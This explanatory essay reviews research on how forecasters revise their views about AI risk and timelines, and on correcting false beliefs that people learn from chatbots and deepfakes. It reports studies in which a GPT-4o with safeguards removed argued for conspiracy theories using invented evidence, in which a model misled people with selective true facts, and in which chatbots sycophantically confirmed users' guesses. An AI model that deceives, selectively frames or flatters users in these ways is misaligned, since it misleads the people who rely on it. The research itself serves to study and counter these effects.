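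All this suggests that the two groups disagree about more than the next few years, but coherent people can have such a disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes, though, that identical priors are doubtful in practice, and these two groups plainly lacked them. Both groups also said that they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This may be conformity, or it may be a sensible inference that peers who changed their minds had learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second more likely, but they did not distinguish between the two.

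### AI progress that both groups had underestimated

Events also tested some of the XPT's short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and on these both experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

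| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Someone undecided about which group understood AI progress better should have moved towards the experts, since their forecasts made each result two to four times as likely as the other group's did. The combined evidence is far weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios, because much the same underlying progress probably produced all four results.

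It's also possible that experts expect a lot from the technologies in their own fields. For example, experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-run risk.

That last result gives little support to either side. Most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, and many concerned rare events or slow trends, on which a rule that predicted "no change" beat individual forecasters. A person can be good at such questions and know little about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. But the benchmark results did undermine one possible reason for low risk estimates, the expectation of slow progress, so it would be useful to know whether the same people then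 revised those estimates.

No public survey seems to have asked the XPT's participants its extinction question again. The closest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. They forecast AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved because the superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much as the experts'.

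So superforecasters do change their minds about AI, at least over nine months of rapid progress. Individual changes were more mixed than the averages, however. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that. Somebody could also come to see AI as more important, moving from "like credit cards" to "like electricity", without becoming any more afraid of extinction. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

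### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

The clearest recent evidence of people changing their views on catastrophe itself comes from the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

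| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The gradient is fairly convincing, particularly because familiarity did not predict people's estimates beforehand, so newcomers had no obvious extra room to rise. The downward movement among experts is less convincing because only two of the ten moved. The other eight chose the same band both times, but the bands were up to 20 points wide, so smaller changes could have gone undetected.

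*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend and may have felt some pressure to agree afterwards. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Soares, whose case the audience had just heard, is a co-author of the study. The second survey took place straight after the event, so it did not measure whether newcomers kept their new estimates for a week. It does suggest that views on AI risk are not generally fixed.

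### The revised dates of 2026

Some people who know the arguments very well did make large public revisions in 2026, but about how soon AI will automate coding, which is a different question. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development, had been moving its dates gradually. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

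METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In even the most aggressive of their earlier model forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

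Nine days later Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Under Bayes' theorem, forecasters should revise their views substantially after a result that their own model made very unlikely. It would be more suspicious if these forecasters had only ever moved towards earlier dates, since the AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario in which AI takes off in 2027. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a record of prominent people's forecasts, shows that they generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in the first months of 2026. That pattern is hard to reconcile with people clinging to a date, although they may have copied one another. The November revision also relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, for which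 METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

These revisions concern when AI will reach certain abilities, and a person can move that date years earlier without changing their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The 2023 sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 but put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%. They also said that progress in many AI capabilities would change their estimate of that risk only a little. If one of them has kept a low estimate through the advances of 2026, that is at least partly what the group said in advance it would do.

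Events could more easily contradict the sceptics' other answers. Superhuman AI within a few years would be hard to reconcile with their expectation that humans will remain the main force in the world until 2450. They also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, though theory had not. Their conditional forecasts give later researchers a record of how much each person thought they should change their view, which the XPT lacked. If METR reports such abilities before 2030 and a sceptic accepts the finding but doesn't change their view, we could call them stubborn by their own standard.

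## Correcting false beliefs that came from an AI system

Unlike the forecasters in the AI risk debates, someone who believes a chatbot's false answer may have no other reason to hold the belief, so a correction can remove the whole basis for it.

In 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, some psychologists warned that attempts to correct false beliefs learned from them would often fail. They reasoned that people consult a chatbot when they are uncertain, which is also when they are easiest to influence. Once a confident answer settles the question, they thought, people stop being curious and pay less attention to later evidence. They based the warning on older research about curiosity, repetition and how children decide whom to trust, not on experiments in which a chatbot misled people and someone then corrected them.

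The claim about confidence now looks too simple. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and tone. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident answers also moved people's ratings but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides. Testing the claim about correction required a different kind of experiment.

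### A false belief that lasted a few minutes

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it between 25 and 75 then talked to an AI model instructed to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the model was allowed to invent evidence. A typical conversation lasted five to six minutes.

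Participants who had heard the case for the theory rated it again and then received a correction in two parts. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. After this they rated the theory a third time. One participant, who had wondered whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, gave ratings of 49 at first, 99 after hearing the case for the theory and 10 after the correction, a much larger change than most participants showed.

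| Model that misled people | Rise in belief | Fall after correction | Final level against baseline | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 19.2 | −5.81 | −0.43 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.4 | −3.20 | −0.27 |

The last column is calculated from the others. The same people gave all three ratings, but the researchers adjusted the rises for starting beliefs, so the figures don't add up exactly.

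Some of the false belief may have survived despite the negative share, because the corrective conversation also supplied facts against the theory, which could have masked it. Siebert and Siebert's ready-made arguments may have done the same. The other half of the first experiment allows a rough check. Those participants heard only the case against their theory, and their belief fell by 12.1 points. If the corrective conversation would have lowered belief by the same amount in people who had not been misled, the misled group ended about 6.3 points too high, roughly a quarter of the 25.7 points that separated the two groups before the correction.

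This estimate could easily be too high. The model that argued against the theories did so as persuasively as possible and could make things up, whereas the corrective model only rebutted particular claims. Still, the estimate shows that some belief could survive despite an overshoot.

People may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they had just confirmed that the AI had probably told them falsehoods. The fourth experiment, which used four newer models, slightly weakens this explanation. Both groups had the corrective conversation, which reversed the effect of the misleading arguments but preserved the effect of the debunking. So the conversation did more than push people away from whatever the previous AI had told them. People could still have been trying to please the researchers, because in both groups they could have done so by expressing disbelief.

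The false beliefs were also fairly weak. In the first experiment the average rating rose from about 55 to the high sixties, and only 7% of the misled participants moved 40 points or more. Most of the misled participants had come to think the theory might have some truth to it. Few of them felt certain, and the 2023 warning was about people who do.

Another limit is that rebutting only the false statements would leave most of the models' arguments unanswered. Only 26.5% of the claims that the first model made for the theories were clearly false, and belief rose by 10.7 points even in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief by 4.55 points, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

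### Exposing the source or answering the claim

In these experiments, the written notice discredited the source, as an outcome debriefing does, and the conversation gave people reasons to think the theory was wrong. Participants gave no rating between the two, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the correction.

Experiments on deepfakes, AI-made videos that appear to show people doing or saying things they never did, isolate the first part. In the second of three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), Americans watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe, then judged his guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle. A control group watched a version with background noise covering the incriminating words.

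The control group averaged −0.29. People who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, and those who had first read that it was a deepfake averaged 0.62. The warning came before the video, so it did not correct an existing belief. By the same calculation, though, about 0.37 of the video's effect (0.91 / 2.43) remained despite the warning. Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. The 47 people who had read either this warning or a general one about deepfakes, and who judged the video fake, still averaged 0.43.

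This resembles the 1985 finding that false scores influenced people who knew in advance that the scores would be false. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible reading. The official existed only in the experiment, and the video was almost all that participants knew about him, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. A voter who sees a labelled deepfake of a real politician has other information to judge by. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each.

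Discrediting the source further may not help. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime. As its title indicates, giving people more reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective. This may be because someone who learns that a man's confession to taking a bribe is fake still doesn't know whether he took it. The firefighter debriefing also left people without the true answer.

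Studies of AI debunking also suggest that content matters more than the source. Boissin, Costello and Alonso had an AI argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. It persuaded them equally well whether they thought it was an AI or a human expert.

How people receive the facts seems to matter too. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. A written list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. After the Trump shooting, the AI had few facts to give and relied more on asking questions and urging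 caution, but the effect was about the same size. A conversation can apparently weaken a belief even when it can't settle the question, though 7 points is a modest change.

### Beliefs that have had time to settle

In the conspiracy experiments, misled participants received the correction immediately and gave their final rating minutes later. The results therefore don't show whether a correction would work on a false belief that someone has held for weeks, or how long its effect would last. Over those weeks, the person may have repeated the belief to friends, acted on it or thought of explanations for it. Thinking of explanations seemed to strengthen beliefs in the firefighter experiments.

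Researchers would find it hard to justify persuading people of a conspiracy theory and leaving them uncorrected for a month. Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors corrected everyone they had misled before the participants left the study. The evidence on longer periods comes from milder errors, and most of it concerns errors that nobody corrected.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested people's memories after a chatbot interviewed them as witnesses, and again a week later.

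| Interview | False memories at once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |

The false memories that the chatbot had encouraged had not faded after a week. The gap between the AI group and the control group still fell from 25.6 points to 16.4, because people in the control group developed more false memories. About two thirds of the chatbot's effect remained. This is good evidence that the memories last, but it does not show how they would respond to a correction. The debriefing in *Unringing the bell* did remove most planted false memories.

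Bad advice can also have a lasting effect. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours covered more of the sample. A simulated AI offered suggestions that were always wrong for one mixture of colours. In the first experiment, students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten samples with that mixture, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a later experiment, people kept making the AI's mistake after its suggestions stopped.

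In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), the same researchers tested whether a warning would help. Their second experiment had 198 participants. Among those who received no warning, when the AI reported disease in healthy samples, the error rate on the critical samples was 35% with the AI and 31% without it. When the AI missed disease, the rate was 24% both with and without it. A short notice at the start that AI systems can be biased and wrong lowered the rates to between 13% and 19%. In a third experiment, people who had read the warning still made more errors than people who had worked without the AI.

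These errors look like belief perseverance, but the researchers only switched the AI off and didn't tell participants which suggestions had been wrong. More than 80% of the people without a warning said they had noticed mistakes, and they could have recognised the bad suggestions by looking carefully at the colours. But people can know that an adviser is sometimes wrong without knowing that a particular lesson was false. The unassisted test also came within minutes, so it can't show whether the bias would last until the next day.

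The best evidence that corrections can last comes from beliefs that had nothing to do with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that short conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they already held by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. This counts against the idea that the effects of a correction always wear off. About four fifths of the belief remained even right after the conversations, but these people had their own reasons for believing, which the chatbot could argue against but not withdraw.

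The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings suggest that a belief's age may matter less than where it came from. Participants had held their theories for less than two weeks, yet the conversations moved them by only about 7 points. The people whom GPT-4o had misled began undecided, and correction reversed the entire increase in their false belief. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including how many facts were available.

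Later surveys of people from the two shooting studies gave mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, and after a second attempt, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk study, 872 people answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation with the debunking AI had made no detectable difference to views of that attack, but those who had had it scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. All these questions concerned other beliefs, so they don't show whether the original corrections lasted.

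### Good and bad reasons for resisting a correction

Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. The better the claim fitted what people already thought, the more they still believed it after the correction. In the second of the paper's two studies, this pattern was clear when participants were told that the system was 67% accurate and weaker when they were told that it was 97% accurate.

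A careful reasoner would behave in much the same way. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, another thinks it is 30% likely, and the checker calls it false. If the checker is right 67% of the time whether claims are true or false, this verdict is about twice as likely for a false claim as for a true one. Under Bayes' theorem, the two people should lower their estimates to 66% and 17%, which leaves them almost as far apart as before. If the checker is right 97% of the time, they should lower them to 11% and 1%. So a link between earlier and later belief doesn't by itself show that anyone resisted the correction. The study would need to show that people changed their estimates less than the checker's stated accuracy warranted.

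Amaddio and colleagues also found that people's earlier beliefs predicted how reliable they found the fact-checker after the correction. Someone who is confident of a claim has some reason to doubt a system that rejects it. But that doubt may then lead them to dismiss later corrections on subjects they know less about.

A person may also never encounter the contrary evidence. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this would affect someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to guess the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that 8-10-12 is ten times as likely to appear under the narrower rule. If a neutral source gave her that sequence, she should become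 91% confident of the narrower rule, and 99% confident after a second such sequence.

But if the chatbot chose those sequences because they fitted her guess, they tell her nothing about which rule is correct. Batista and Griffiths express this as

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where h is a possible rule, d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is the example that the chatbot supplies. Averaged over the guesses that users might make and the examples they would receive, each rule is exactly as probable after the exchange as before it. Each individual user, meanwhile, grows more confident of whatever she guessed first.

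In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, which was that all three had to be even. Of the participants who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable.

No one in this experiment had a discredited belief, and every sequence was a true example of the rule, but the experiment suggests how a discredited belief could return. Someone who accepts a correction but still half suspects the old answer was right might ask a chatbot about it, receive a few supporting examples and treat them as new evidence. This would look like belief perseverance, although the person would be responding to evidence that arrived after the correction. Nobody appears to have tested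 this possibility.

Correcting one belief may also do little to protect someone from the next false claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, with and without help from a chatbot. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it. On new items they judged alone after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, but on items they judged alone before each conversation, it did not change significantly. The study is only weak evidence that the help made people worse, because it had so few participants and only four new items in each test after a conversation. It is better evidence that the help failed to teach them a lasting skill, since neither test showed an improvement.
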